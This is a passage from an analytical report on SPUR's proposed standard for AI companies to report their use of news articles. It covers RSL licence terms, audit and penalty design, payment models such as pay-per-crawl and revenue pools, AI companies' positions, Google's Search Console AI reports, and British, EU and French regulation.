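The profile's sample licence uses Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format for licence terms that software can read. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may or may not visit. The RSL Collective (2025), the non-profit that maintains RSL, presents it as a way to add licence terms to these instructions. A publisher can put a line in robots.txt that points to its licence.

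The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) has an element for reporting requirements and uses the SPUR profile as its example. The committee must have added the example after first publishing RSL 1.0 in December 2025, because SPUR launched in February 2026.

Suppose the local paper wants a penny each time one of its articles contributes to an AI answer. Its licence might contain this:

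```xml
<license>
  <permits type="usage">ai-input</permits>
  <payment type="use">
    <amount currency="GBP">0.01</amount>
  </payment>
  <reporting type="telemetry"
             endpoint="https://collector.example/events"
             profile="https://contenttelemetry.org/profiles/spur">
    {
      "privacy_level": "minimal",
      "conformance_level": "grounding"
    }
  </reporting>
</license>
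```

- `permits` allows AI companies to feed the articles into a model, which includes grounding.
- `payment` sets the price and what it applies to.
- `endpoint` is where the reports must end up. An agent may send them through a telemetry consumer, so this need not be the address it contacts itself.
- `profile` identifies SPUR's rules.
- `privacy_level` is a minimum. The AI company must disclose at least this much about the conversation and may disclose more.
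- `conformance_level` is the lowest level of reporting the paper will accept. It is the only setting that SPUR requires in this block.

RSL makes the reports a condition of permission to use the articles. A company that doesn't recognise the SPUR profile, or can't comply with it, must treat its use as unlicensed. The condition doesn't depend on payment, so a small site could let AI agents use its articles free in exchange for the data.

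This works only with companies that choose to follow RSL, since the file can't stop a bot from reading a page. A company that used an article without reporting it couldn't rely on the licence as a defence. But it would need one only where copyright law requires a licence, and courts are still deciding when it does. RSL also has optional servers that issue licence tokens to crawlers, so a publisher can turn away any crawler without one.

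A publisher that copied the samples could exclude a use it is willing to charge for. The local paper's licence permits only `ai-input`, so RSL's rules exclude every other use, including `ai-index`, which covers putting articles into an AI system's own index or retrieval database. The RSL committee's telemetry example also omits `ai-index`. An agent that grounded an answer in a stored copy might therefore report the use correctly and still breach the licence. If the paper is willing to charge for stored copies, it should permit both `ai-input` and `ai-index`.

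Changes to a licence can also be slow to reach AI companies, because RSL lets a company rely on its copy for 30 days before checking for a new one, unless the publisher sets a different period. If the paper switched to another telemetry consumer, the new manifest could reach agents within hours while companies using the old licence still sent reports to the previous address. Setting the period to one day would avoid most of this delay.

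The preview of the SPUR profile lists reporting frequency among the terms a licence can set, but its sample has no field for it. OpenAttribution's commerce profile, the version for shopping, includes a sample licence that requires the level "citation". The preview's three levels are retrieval, grounding and attribution, so an AI company's software might reject that licence as impossible to comply with.

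### What the contract still has to settle

RSL has fields for links to the full legal terms and to a publisher's own licensing page, but none for a right to inspect an AI company's records or a penalty for incorrect reports. Its "audit" reporting category covers periodic or total figures that the AI company itself supplies.

Buttle expects publishers to negotiate an audit clause. It would have to specify who chooses the auditor, how often audits can happen, how far back they can go, and whether they cover the company's full logs or only the reports it sent. An auditor who could see only those reports could not find any that the company had failed to send.

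The parties also need to agree on what they are counting. RSL's "use" payment applies when an article contributes to an answer, while a grounded event may record only that the agent loaded the article. If the local paper billed a penny for every grounded event, the AI company could object that some of the articles had not contributed to any answer. The paper could object too if one event covered a whole conversation, since it would receive only a penny for a conversation with ten answers. The contract could avoid both disputes by defining one grounded event as one use, although this would be a crude measure.

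The contract also needs a rule for missing reports, such as charging for the missing days at the average of the previous four weeks. It should cover search services that fetch articles for the agent, and limit what the company discloses about users, since the SPUR profile sets only a minimum.

The remedy for underreporting affects how much the company has to gain from it. Suppose a company leaves out £1,000 of uses and an audit has a one-in-four chance of finding this. If the company then owes only the missing £1,000, underreporting costs it £250 on average and saves it £1,000. More generally, if $q$ is the chance of discovery and the company must pay $k$ times the missing amount, underreporting loses money on average only when

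$$qk>1.$$

With $q$ at one in four, the company would have to pay more than four times the missing fees. That would be harsh if a bug in its phone app had caused the omission, so the parties might apply the penalty only to repeated omissions or to gaps above, say, 5%. English courts can also refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. If the AI company needed the articles, a right to end the licence might deter omissions more than a multiple of the missing fees would.

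### Flat fees and pay-per-crawl

Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing agreements, had logged 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). He found that training is becoming less common in the deals. Pachal (2026) suggests in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that this is because companies don't want to build a system to pay for training while a court might soon declare it free. The shift suits SPUR's standard, whose five events don't include training.

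A flat fee is the simplest way to pay for live answers. The New York Times' agreement with Amazon appears to use one, although the companies did not disclose the price when they announced it. Le Monde has guaranteed minimum payments from its AI deals. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported another multi-year agreement on 30 November. Condé Nast supplied one of the editors of the RSL specification, so a publisher can support a standard licence and still prefer its own deal.

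An AI company on a flat fee pays the same however often it uses an article. It has little reason to underreport during the contract, but it may prefer low figures at renewal. The publisher earns nothing extra from appearing in more answers, so it has no financial reason to write for AI agents. It gets the best price by being hard to replace or posing a serious legal threat. Flat fees also require a negotiation with each publisher, which leaves most of them out. OpenAI has signed only about 20 publisher deals, according to Tobitt, and faces a similar number of lawsuits.

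Pay-per-crawl schemes charge each time a bot fetches a page. The RSL Technical Steering Committee gives an example price of $0.015 per crawl. RSL also supports the x402 protocol, in which the website answers a bot's request with a demand for payment and the bot pays automatically to get the page. The publisher's own server or CDN can count the visits, so the publisher doesn't have to trust the AI company's reports.

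Pay-per-crawl doesn't charge for the reuse of stored copies. If an agent drew on one copy for 1,000 answers, the publisher would get 1.5 cents in total. A licence that charged the same price for every retrieved event, and counted each use of a stored copy as a retrieval, would bring in $15. Paying per crawl therefore encourages AI companies to keep copies longer or buy them from a scraping service. Pachal cites an estimate that data brokers already earn about $1 billion a year reselling scraped content, and very little of this reaches the newsrooms that produced it.

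Publishers paid by the crawl would gain from splitting a long article over several pages, or from making small changes to old stories so that AI companies had to fetch them again, though neither would improve the journalism.

### Paying for a contribution to the answer

Google's AI contribution pilot comes closest to paying for grounding. According to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026), it pays when an article "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Publishers see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, but not how Google calculated it. They can leave at any time. The pilot has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones.

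The payments seem small and uneven. *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the roughly 100 participants were getting about 0.1% of their advertising revenue. The same investigation found that one publisher had earned more than $1 million in a year and another $50,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026). At 0.1%, the first publisher would need over $1 billion in advertising revenue, which very few have, so the percentage is probably a typical figure that doesn't apply to the highest earner. Participants also said the payments were hard to predict, according to *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

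Reports in SPUR's format would make a payment like this easier to judge. If a publisher earned $50,000 in a year and knew that Google had grounded 5 million answers in its articles, it could calculate that it earned one cent per answer and compare this with other offers. It still couldn't check how Google decides which contributions are significant. Google announced in June that it was adding figures on how pages appear in its AI search features to Search Console, but an appearance is closer to a presented event than to a grounded one.

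Google also pays news publications, through a licensing programme, to deliver content and let it use that content to develop new AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). Microsoft instead runs the Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers set their own terms for offering content to AI developers and earn money according to use.

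Charging for every grounded event would reward publishers for clear, self-contained articles that answer common questions, but it could also reward them for producing many versions of the same explainer. An AI company could cut its bill by loading fewer articles, or by choosing a free source over a better paid one. It could also summarise an article once and reuse the summary, so a licence would have to state whether that counts as using the article. Google's approach avoids paying for articles that the model loaded but did not use, but it lets the paying company decide which articles those are.

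### Paying for credit or clicks

A price per citation would reward publishers for exclusives, because an agent that repeats one needs to say where it came from. But AI companies would then pay least for answers that cite no sources. A licence could prevent this by charging the same for uncredited use, or by requiring the agent to credit any article it relies on. By contrast, RSL offers an arrangement that lets the AI company give visible credit and a working link instead of paying.

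Affiliate marketing already pays for clicks that lead to sales. OpenAttribution's commerce profile makes every source in the record of a click eligible for a share, but lets the parties decide the size of each share. News publishers have less reason to want payment per click, because it would not compensate them for visits lost to AI answers. It would also encourage publishers to write teasing headlines and AI companies to put links where few users notice them.

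### A share of revenue

The Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) launched in November 2026 with Yahoo Scout, Yahoo's AI search engine, as its first licensee. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the ILC is the new name for RSL's licensing body. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, which describes a group of more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms. The RSL Collective had earlier told the UK Parliament, in its *Written evidence (AIC0023)*, that over 1,500 organisations had announced support for RSL. That figure included technology companies and standards bodies, so the two numbers don't show that membership doubled.

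Under collective licensing, which is common in music, an organisation sells one licence for the work of all its members and divides the money among them. For news, this would spare AI developers from signing hundreds of thousands of separate deals, a problem the Reuters Institute describes. It could also include small publishers that no AI company would bother to negotiate with. Some small publishers already earn royalties from AI tools that businesses use internally. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* gives the example of Factiva, Dow Jones's content marketplace for companies.

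Yahoo pays the ILC a blanket fee linked to revenue. ILC co-founder Doug Leeds would not tell Guaglione how much, but he said the percentage rises as revenue grows, which makes it cheaper for new AI companies to start. The publishers share the risk, since they will receive little from a product that earns little, however often it uses their work.

The ILC's rules for dividing the fee take account of whether an AI product retrieved an article, grounded an answer in it, displayed it or credited it. In a short item for Nieman Lab, Deck (2026) quotes Guaglione's example, in which an article used to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results credited to the Associated Press. These distinctions closely match the first four of SPUR's events, so the ILC needs much the same data, whatever format Yahoo uses to send it. *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025), from the American publishers'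 trade body News/Media Alliance, lists distributing payments fairly and accurately as a duty of such collectives, often according to actual use as far as the cost allows.

Supporters of collective licensing expect it to raise a lot of money. Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated on the day of Guaglione's article that it could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Veseling (2026), in *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*, quotes an RSL executive who valued the opportunity at $100 billion. The first figure comes from an economic model and the second from someone selling the licence, so the payments in Google's pilot are a better guide to what a large buyer pays today. In July, Cosmin Ene, an advocate of payment per use whom Langer cites, expected meaningful revenue to take another 12 to 24 months.

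### Dividing £50,000

Suppose an AI product earns £500,000 in a month and its owner has agreed to share 10% of this between two publishers. The simplest rule is to choose one event and divide the pool in proportion to it. If the pool is $P$ and publisher $i$ has $n_i$ events, its payment is

$$P\times\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

AI agents fetch and load publisher A's articles more often, but they credit publisher B more often and send it more readers.

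| Event counted | Publisher A | Publisher B | A receives | B receives | Value of one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 100,000 | 30,000 | £38,462 | £11,538 | £0.38 |
| Grounded | 40,000 | 20,000 | £33,333 | £16,667 | £0.83 |
| Cited | 5,000 | 10,000 | £16,667 | £33,333 | £3.33 |
| Clicks | 500 | 1,500 | £12,500 | £37,500 | £25.00 |

A would get about three times as much under the first rule as under the last for the same activity. A might be a news agency whose reports give agents the basic facts, and B might be a well-known newspaper whose name reassures users. Each could make a reasonable case for the rule that pays it more.

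A compromise would be to give each type of event a points value. If a grounding earned one point and a citation earned $w$ points, A would have $40{,}000+5{,}000w$ points and B would have $20{,}000+10{,}000w$. When $w$ is 4, the totals are equal and each publisher gets £25,000. A would argue for a lower weight and B for a higher one. The ILC's rules need such weights, and with thousands of members the ILC will have many of these arguments to settle.

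A shared pool also changes who gains from bad data. If the AI company paid a fixed 83p for each grounding, leaving 10% of them out of its reports would save it about £5,000. With a pool, the company owes £50,000 whatever it reports, so it has little reason to leave anything out. Errors would move money between publishers. If the reports omitted 10% of A's groundings and none of B's, A would lose about £1,190 and B would gain the same amount.

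Publishers would have a stronger motive to inflate their own counts, because each extra event would take money from other publishers. If retrievals decided the split and A spread every article over two pages, its count might double to 200,000 and its share would rise to £43,478. The extra money would come from B, not the AI company. The organisation running the pool would therefore need rules for publishers as well as AI companies.

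None of these formulas determines the size of the pool. Pachal argues that buyers still set the price, and cites the media writer Brian Morrissey's suggestion that most content isn't distinctive enough to command much money, since an AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe. Usage reports can't show how distinctive A's articles are, because 40,000 groundings could mean that an agent depended on A's reporting or that it picked A from a dozen sources with the same facts. A could test this by withholding its articles for a month to see whether the AI company offered more to get them back, but few publishers could afford the test if the company used another publisher's articles instead.

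### RSL and the advertising industry's protocols

The IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, has its own Content Monetization Protocols (CoMP) for AI use of publishers' content. According to Digiday, the main difference is that CoMP focuses on what happens before a bot takes an article, while SPUR's standard focuses on what happens afterwards.

| | SPUR's standard | RSL | CoMP |
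|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Reporting what an AI system did with an article | Stating permission, price and conditions | Managing bots and charging for access |
| When it matters most | From the fetch onwards | Before the fetch | Before the fetch |
| Who leads it | News publishers | A committee with editors from publishers and technology companies | An advertising standards body |

A publisher could use CoMP to govern a bot's access to its site, RSL to set the terms, and SPUR's reports to show what the AI company owed under those terms. The three overlap when a bot fetches a page, because RSL and CoMP both deal with payment for access and SPUR's retrieved event records the same visit. A publisher that charged for crawls under one scheme and for retrievals under another could bill an AI company twice for one page, so the contract should allow only one of these charges.

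RSL also lets a publisher charge each time an AI company trains a model on its articles, but SPUR's standard has no event that could be used to count those training runs. A licence covering both training and live answers would probably need a fixed sum for training and could use reports to set the payment for live answers.

An RSL licence can name any organisation's reporting profile, not just SPUR's. It can also name several, and the AI company must then satisfy all of them. If the advertising industry or a large AI company published a rival profile, publishers could demand different reports for the same use, which SPUR created its standard to avoid.

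## Getting AI companies to report

A licence can require reports only from a company that signs it or chooses to follow it. By early December 2026, no large AI company had publicly agreed to use SPUR's standard, although several had talked to SPUR and Google had expanded its own reporting system.

### Where the companies stand

SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to its new Licensing Advisory Board. None had confirmed a place by 5 October, when Abu-Fadel reported the invitation. Eight days later, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *NYT, AFP and The Economist join SPUR coalition on AI content use* that no company had committed to the standard, and none appears to have announced a commitment since.

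| Company | Known contact with SPUR | Answer when Digiday asked about the board | Its own usage reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In discussions by August; knew of the draft but did not comment on it | None | Begun, according to Springer |
| Anthropic | In discussions by August | None | None that Springer mentioned |
| Google | In discussions by August | It "frequently" engages with SPUR and other associations | In Search Console |
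| Meta | None that SPUR has announced | None | None that Springer mentioned |
| Microsoft | Attended the London feedback session | None | Begun, according to Springer |

The information about the August discussions comes from SPUR's own update to its members, which the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards* summarises. The update also names Mistral, a French AI company. In July, Buttle told Langer that he was having "super interesting conversations with the largest players", but wouldn't name them.

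A company that didn't answer a reporter hasn't necessarily refused SPUR's invitation, and Google's answer could mean either yes or no. One of the five may also be taking part in SPUR's planned pilots, since SPUR hasn't named the participants. Microsoft seems the most likely early adopter. It came to the feedback session, and its content marketplace pays publishers by use, so it must already count uses of some kind.

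The list of five leaves out Amazon and Perplexity, both of which pay news publishers. If only those five adopted the standard, publishers would still get no reports from some well-known AI agents.

### The Licensing Advisory Board

SPUR wants the board to ensure that its technical standards are "shaped and agreed by the ecosystem that will run on them", according to the announcement that Sweeting quotes. The board is meant for organisations that build or own the technology connecting publishers with AI systems, and for those that license journalism for AI or plan to. Springer expected it to have about 20 members, all invited, and to hold its first meeting in October. SPUR does not appear to have published a list of members or an account of that meeting.

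The board could fill most of its seats without any large AI company, because delivery networks and content marketplaces also qualify. Such a board could still improve the standard, but its approval would be weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would send reports.

Abu-Fadel points out that accepting SPUR's invitation to join the advisory board doesn't amount to adopting the standard, so a company could attend every meeting and never send a record. A seat also doesn't seem to give a company a veto, since the word "advisory" suggests that final decisions stay with SPUR's own board of news publishers.

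An AI company might still want to join so that it could argue for a narrower definition of grounding, or for daily reports instead of real-time ones, before publishers start writing the present rules into licences. Publishers would have to decide how much to concede. AI companies would find it easier to adopt a standard they helped write, but they would also be helping to define the units used to calculate what they may later have to pay.

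### What Google already reports

In June, Google added separate reports on its AI features to Search Console. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), they cover AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search, and AI features in Discover, its feed of recommended articles. Google had previously counted a site's appearances in these features only within the site's overall search figures. Website owners had wanted separate figures since AI Overviews began displacing ordinary results in 2024, as PPC Land's *Google finally gives Search Console its own generative AI visibility reports* (2026) explains.

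The first reports showed impressions but not clicks, and Google released them in Britain before other countries. The worldwide release began at the end of August, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*. On 1 December, Google started adding clicks and the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by impressions. Groups of related searches and the site's share of AI impressions are still to come, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

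*New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces Google's definitions, which match only part of SPUR's list.

| SPUR's event | Closest figure from Google | What Google's figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | None | Everything |
| Grounded | None | Everything |
| Cited | Impressions, in part | Credit without a link |
| Presented | Impressions: how often users were shown links to the site | Content shown without a link |
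| Engaged | Clicks through to the site | Copying, expanding and sharing |

The missing grounding figure matters most. If Google's AI takes a fact from the local paper but links only to the national paper, the local paper's report doesn't show that its work was used. Google pays the publishers in its contribution pilot when an article contributes significantly to an answer, so it must already estimate something close to grounding, but it has chosen not to publish that estimate for everyone. Shelby (2026) also warns, in *Google Now Reports AI Search Impressions. Here's How To Read Them*, that impressions don't show why Google used a page or whether the link mattered to anyone.

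Google shows totals on its own website, normally by day in Search Console, while the SPUR Coalition's preview profile requires individual events, sent in real time to an address the publisher chooses. Google's reports would not meet the profile even at its lowest level, because they contain no retrievals. However, any website owner can read them today without a licence, a developer or SPUR.

Google offers more than SPUR would require in two ways. Its query groups will show publishers roughly what people were searching for, while SPUR's sample licence doesn't require any description of the user's question. Google's impression share may also show publishers how large a part they play in the answers, depending on what Google divides by. Publishers can't work this out from their own event records.

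Google announced the click data with a favourable statistic. Among sites that appear in its AI features every day, half get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. Schwartz admits to chuckling at claims like this. A site can be in that half and still have lost visits. Suppose a newspaper used to appear in the results of 2,000 searches and got 100 clicks, a rate of 5%. Google now answers half of those searches with AI. The newspaper gets 50 clicks from the 1,000 ordinary searches and 12 from the 200 AI answers that link to it. Its click-through rate is 6% in AI answers and 5.2% overall (62 clicks from 1,200 appearances), but its visits have fallen by 38%.

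Springer says Microsoft and OpenAI have also begun reporting, but Abu-Fadel doesn't detail what they count. Google alone uses "impression" for something between SPUR's cited and presented events. A publisher that added Google's impressions to another company's citations would be combining different measures, which is the best argument for a common format. But only publishers gain much from comparable figures, and an AI company whose figures looked poor next to a rival's might not want them compared.

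### Why a company might report, or refuse

The AI companies have said very little in public about SPUR's standard, so most of their reasons have to be inferred from their interests.

One possible benefit for AI companies is better material. A publisher can supply clean text with the right date, author and corrections, while a scraper may pick up an old version mixed with advertisements. But Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* reports that Wikipedia had offered a paid feed of its content for years, and AI companies scraped the site anyway. Wikipedia began to win licensing agreements only after it complained publicly. Clean data may therefore make a deal more attractive but not be enough to secure one.

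Buttle's commercial argument is that the market will develop so that a company that won't report is "unlikely to be able to access the most valuable IP on the internet". This forecast depends on publishers being able to keep their articles from companies that don't report. At present, those companies can often get the text from a scraping service or a copy on another site.

Cost is probably a minor objection for the largest companies. The trade secrets that individual events could give away are a more serious one.

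Google says it withholds individual searches from Search Console because so many are unique that showing them would break its privacy rules. That would be a strong objection to SPUR's "full" privacy level, which includes the text of the question, but a much weaker one to the minimal level. Google could meet most of SPUR's aims by reporting daily totals of grounded answers for each article and leaving out the smallest numbers.

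The reports could also become evidence against AI companies that use articles without a licence, so those companies' lawyers would be reluctant to approve them. US copyright law normally allows a court to award at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose an unlicensed company told a newspaper that it had grounded answers in 10,000 of the newspaper's registered articles. If a court found infringement and treated every article as a separate work, the minimum award would be $7.5 million.

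Withholding reports doesn't remove this risk, because courts can order disclosure. In the New York Times' case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and most local papers couldn't afford one.

The danger largely disappears once the publisher has granted a licence covering the use. AI companies are therefore much more likely to start by reporting to the publishers they already pay, and publishers without deals, who know the least, would get reports last. SPUR hopes that usage data will lead to licences, but these publishers may need a licence before they get the data.

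Each company also has a reason to wait for the others. The first to report would pay for the reporting and disclose information about its business while its rivals did neither. Unlike a voluntary standard, a rule that took effect for all of them on the same day would remove that disadvantage.

### Lawsuits and settlements

Sweeting names legal liability as one thing that could change the companies' minds, and cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement shows that copyright claims can be very expensive, but it is less useful as a guide to news retrieval. The case concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the judge had found the training itself to be fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. An AI company could conclude that it needs to buy its books but doesn't need to change how its agent retrieves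 news.

Publishers have several cases of their own. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and USA Today Co. and several of its newspapers sued OpenAI in October. The US Justice Department has weakened the threat of such lawsuits by siding with OpenAI in one case, arguing that training on publishers' work can be fair use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*.

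A ruling on training would not decide whether an agent may fetch today's article and summarise it for a user. The legal questions differ because a summary can replace a visit to the newspaper much more directly than a trained model does. Buttle is waiting for a US precedent on retrieval-augmented generation, which he told Langer is "likely to force a licensing market into existence", though he gives no date. But if a US court found this kind of retrieval to be fair use, AI companies would lose their main legal reason to buy licences, and publishers would lose the contracts in which they hoped to require reports.

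A settlement could bring reporting about sooner. The New York Times, now a member of SPUR, could ask for reports in SPUR's format as part of any agreement to end its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Nothing suggests that it has done so, but such an agreement would make OpenAI or Microsoft build a reporting system, and extending that system to other publishers would then cost much less.

### Blocking AI agents together

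Publishers could refuse access to any AI company that doesn't report. According to Digiday, SPUR's reasoning is that no single publisher can force OpenAI or Google to accept its terms, but dozens might if they coordinate on blocking, telemetry and licensing. SPUR hasn't announced a joint block, and competition law limits how far rivals may agree to refuse a customer.

How well it would work depends on how many places have the same facts. If $n$ sites carry a story and each blocks the agent independently with probability $b$, the chance that the agent finds no open copy is

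$$b^n.$$

If ten sites carry a story, the chance that all of them block the agent is 0.1% when half of all sites block it, and 35% when nine in ten do. For an exclusive on one site, the chance is $b$, the share of sites that block. Blocking would therefore achieve almost nothing for a widely covered story like the mayor's resignation, but it might work for the local paper's investigation until somebody rewrote it.

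A coalition helps because its sites would decide together. If all ten belonged to SPUR and blocked the agent on the same day, the story would disappear from the agent's results. SPUR's members include some of the world's largest news organisations, but for most big stories the agent could still use a non-member's site. The Associated Press's reports appear on a great many clients' sites, so blocking the agent from its own site alone would do little, but it could require its clients to block the agent too.

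Google was long the hardest company to block, because publishers feared losing their place in ordinary search results. It now lets sites opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Digital Applied's *GSC AI Reports* (2026), a guide from a marketing agency, says the control came to Britain first, took effect on 17 June and does not lower a site's ordinary search rankings. Google has since extended it worldwide. Digital Applied still advises most businesses against opting out, because they would also lose their links in the AI answers. If a newspaper opted out, a competitor's link would probably take its place unless its competitors opted out too.

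### Naming scrapers in public

Some SPUR members have been acting as scrapers on their own sites to find out which defences work. Buttle told Digiday in July that SPUR planned to publish a version of the findings and that publishers should "start to call that out". By August, SPUR had finished the first exercises and was preparing a report for its members. It does not appear to have published a public version.

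Wikipedia's experience suggests that publicity can influence AI companies, but Wikipedia is free, run by volunteers and widely liked, so the dispute made the companies look worse than one with a newspaper group would. The tests are also more likely to identify the scraping services than the AI companies that buy from them. Naming a little-known service may not embarrass it, since its customers may have chosen it for its ability to scrape. Showing which well-known AI agents used the service would have more effect, but to do that SPUR would need some of the records the standard is meant to provide.

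About 300 publishers also asked the US Congress in September to ban stealth AI bots, which hide what they are when they visit a site. A ban would make publishers' own counts of retrievals more complete and blocking more effective, but it would give them no data on grounding or citation.

### British and European rules

Britain has probably done the most to get data out of Google. In October 2025 its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, gave Google's search business "strategic market status", which allows the regulator to set binding rules for it. The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini chatbot. In January 2026 the regulator proposed that Google should let publishers keep their work out of its AI answers. Google released its opt-out control and its first AI reports in Britain five months later.

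The click data followed a similar course. On 2 November, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google had nothing to announce about further AI search data, with a British compliance date approaching. Four weeks later, Google released click data to sites worldwide. The deadline very likely comes from the regulator's rules for Google, and the timing suggests that these rules contributed to the release, although Google presented it as a way to help websites get discovered. If so, British rules have benefited publishers worldwide. However, they let Google choose its own format, and they don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

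No European Union rule appears to require AI companies to report the use of individual articles in answers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a general summary of their training data, but this does not cover retrieval. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. It could lead to binding obligations, including some form of reporting, but these investigations commonly take years.

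France has gone further on data, with a law that obliges online services to give press publishers the information they need to assess what the services owe them. In July, the French competition authority ordered Meta to resume negotiating in good faith and to hand over data on payments within 15 days (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). That data need not resemble SPUR's five events, but the regulator imposed a disclosure deadline on a large technology company, which SPUR can't do. In August, APIG, a French publishers' alliance, brought a complaint against Google to the same authority, 20 days after AI Overviews and AI Mode arrived in France.

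APIG was also one of seven publisher groups that approached the EU and Canada before their summit in Montreal on 29 and 30 October. The others were the European Newspaper Publishers' Association, the European Magazine Media Association, the European Publishers Council, News Media Europe, News Media Canada and Magazines Canada. They asked for the leaders' joint declaration to include a "firm commitment" to conditions that support independent and sustainable media. They also asked for the legal and technical means to control, monitor and charge for the use of their articles, and they backed SPUR's standard.

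The backing isn't independent, since the European Publishers Council had joined SPUR in June. Rijo notes that the request named no technology company and included no draft legal text. It is unclear whether the leaders took it up. Even a sympathetic sentence in the declaration would have been a political statement that AI companies could ignore until a government turned it into law.

The Canadian public might support such a law. In a survey of more than 2,400 adults for News Media Canada, 71% agreed that the government should stop AI companies from taking and repackaging news without permission or payment. This is weak evidence of support for a particular reporting rule, because the question came from one of the seven groups and few people would defend taking things without permission. Sweeting doubts that governments will settle the matter, because attempts to make one technical standard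 compulsory have a poor record. A law could avoid this problem by requiring certain information, such as the number of grounded answers per publisher each month, and accepting SPUR's format as one way to provide it.

### Earlier alliances and the DVD

Publishers have worked together before, with little success. When automated trading took over online advertising, they failed to stop buyers from treating their ad space as interchangeable. The alliances they formed to sell that space became a few more sellers among dozens, as Alessandro De Zanche, a consultant and former executive at the newspaper group News UK, told Digiday.

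De Zanche thinks SPUR differs from earlier efforts because it concerns permission instead of price, and because it is led by lawyers, editors and chief executives instead of advertising specialists. The second reason is more convincing, because permission and price are hard to separate when most publishers would give permission for the right price. An AI company that needs only one account of an event can still make newspapers compete to supply it. A reporting format does have one advantage over a joint sales operation, which is that members can use it while competing for deals. A publisher can therefore sign with OpenAI on its own without undermining the group.

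Sweeting compares SPUR's ambition with DVD licensing. Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the encryption on the discs, so manufacturers who wanted their players to show Hollywood films had to accept the studios' conditions, including some on the design of the player. People soon cracked the encryption and copied films, but manufacturers kept signing the licence because they wanted to sell players in ordinary shops.

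News publishers have no such lock. A film on an encrypted disc was useless without a key, but an article on the web has to be readable to attract readers. Sweeting stresses that studios and manufacturers developed the DVD together before anyone had bought one, while AI companies had already built their products and shaped people's habits when SPUR began. He asks whether SPUR's work is "too little, too late" but doesn't answer. He had been sceptical in March, but by October he credited SPUR with undeniable progress.

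The later history of the DVD is a little more encouraging for SPUR than his comparison suggests. The broken copy protection mattered less than one might expect, because a small number of well-known manufacturers wanted to do business legally. The most popular AI agents are also run by a handful of well-known companies, which have investors, business customers and courts to think about. If licensed news became a normal part of their products, these companies might accept the burden of reporting even though they could get the text elsewhere.

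Buttle told Langer that SPUR is deliberately starting with the companies that connect publishers to AI developers and will then move on to the developers. He expects usage reports to become as basic to licensing as impressions are to advertising. In October he called version 1.0 a "first step". Starting with the intermediaries makes sense because they earn money from licensed access and so have good reason to support the standard. But the companies SPUR has recruited are the ones that needed the least persuasion, and they can't see what happens to an article after they hand it over.

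SPUR is late for training, since the developers of today's models have already collected their text. It is less late for live answers, because an agent needs new reporting every day and publishers can change the terms for future articles. The more immediate risk is that publishers come to rely on the AI companies' own dashboards. Google's went from showing impressions in one country to showing clicks worldwide in six months. A publisher that has built its weekly figures around Search Console may care less about the missing grounding numbers, and Google will then have less reason to supply them in anyone else's format.

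## Judging whether the standard would make the news market fairer

SPUR wants its standard to make the digital news market "fairer and more transparent", according to Granger's report on the release. Honest reports from AI companies would make the market more transparent, but whether they would make it fairer depends on what publishers mean by fairness.

### What publishers mean by "fairer"

According to Rijo, the seven publisher groups that approached the EU and Canada in October wanted payment, control over who may use their articles, and information about that use. Usage reports directly provide only the information.

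The reports give publishers no new power to refuse AI use of their work. A publisher that had refused an AI agent could check the reports for uses that shouldn't have happened, but a company that ignores refusals is unlikely to report those uses. AI companies still write many of the terms. Rijo notes that in October the European Publishers Council asked the European Commission to halt Meta's new crawling terms. Meta had removed the word "train" from one clause, but the council argued that the clause still didn't rule out training or AI-generated answers. Publishers are looking to the law for more control. British newspaper executives and editors asked the prime minister to back an AI transparency bill, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*.

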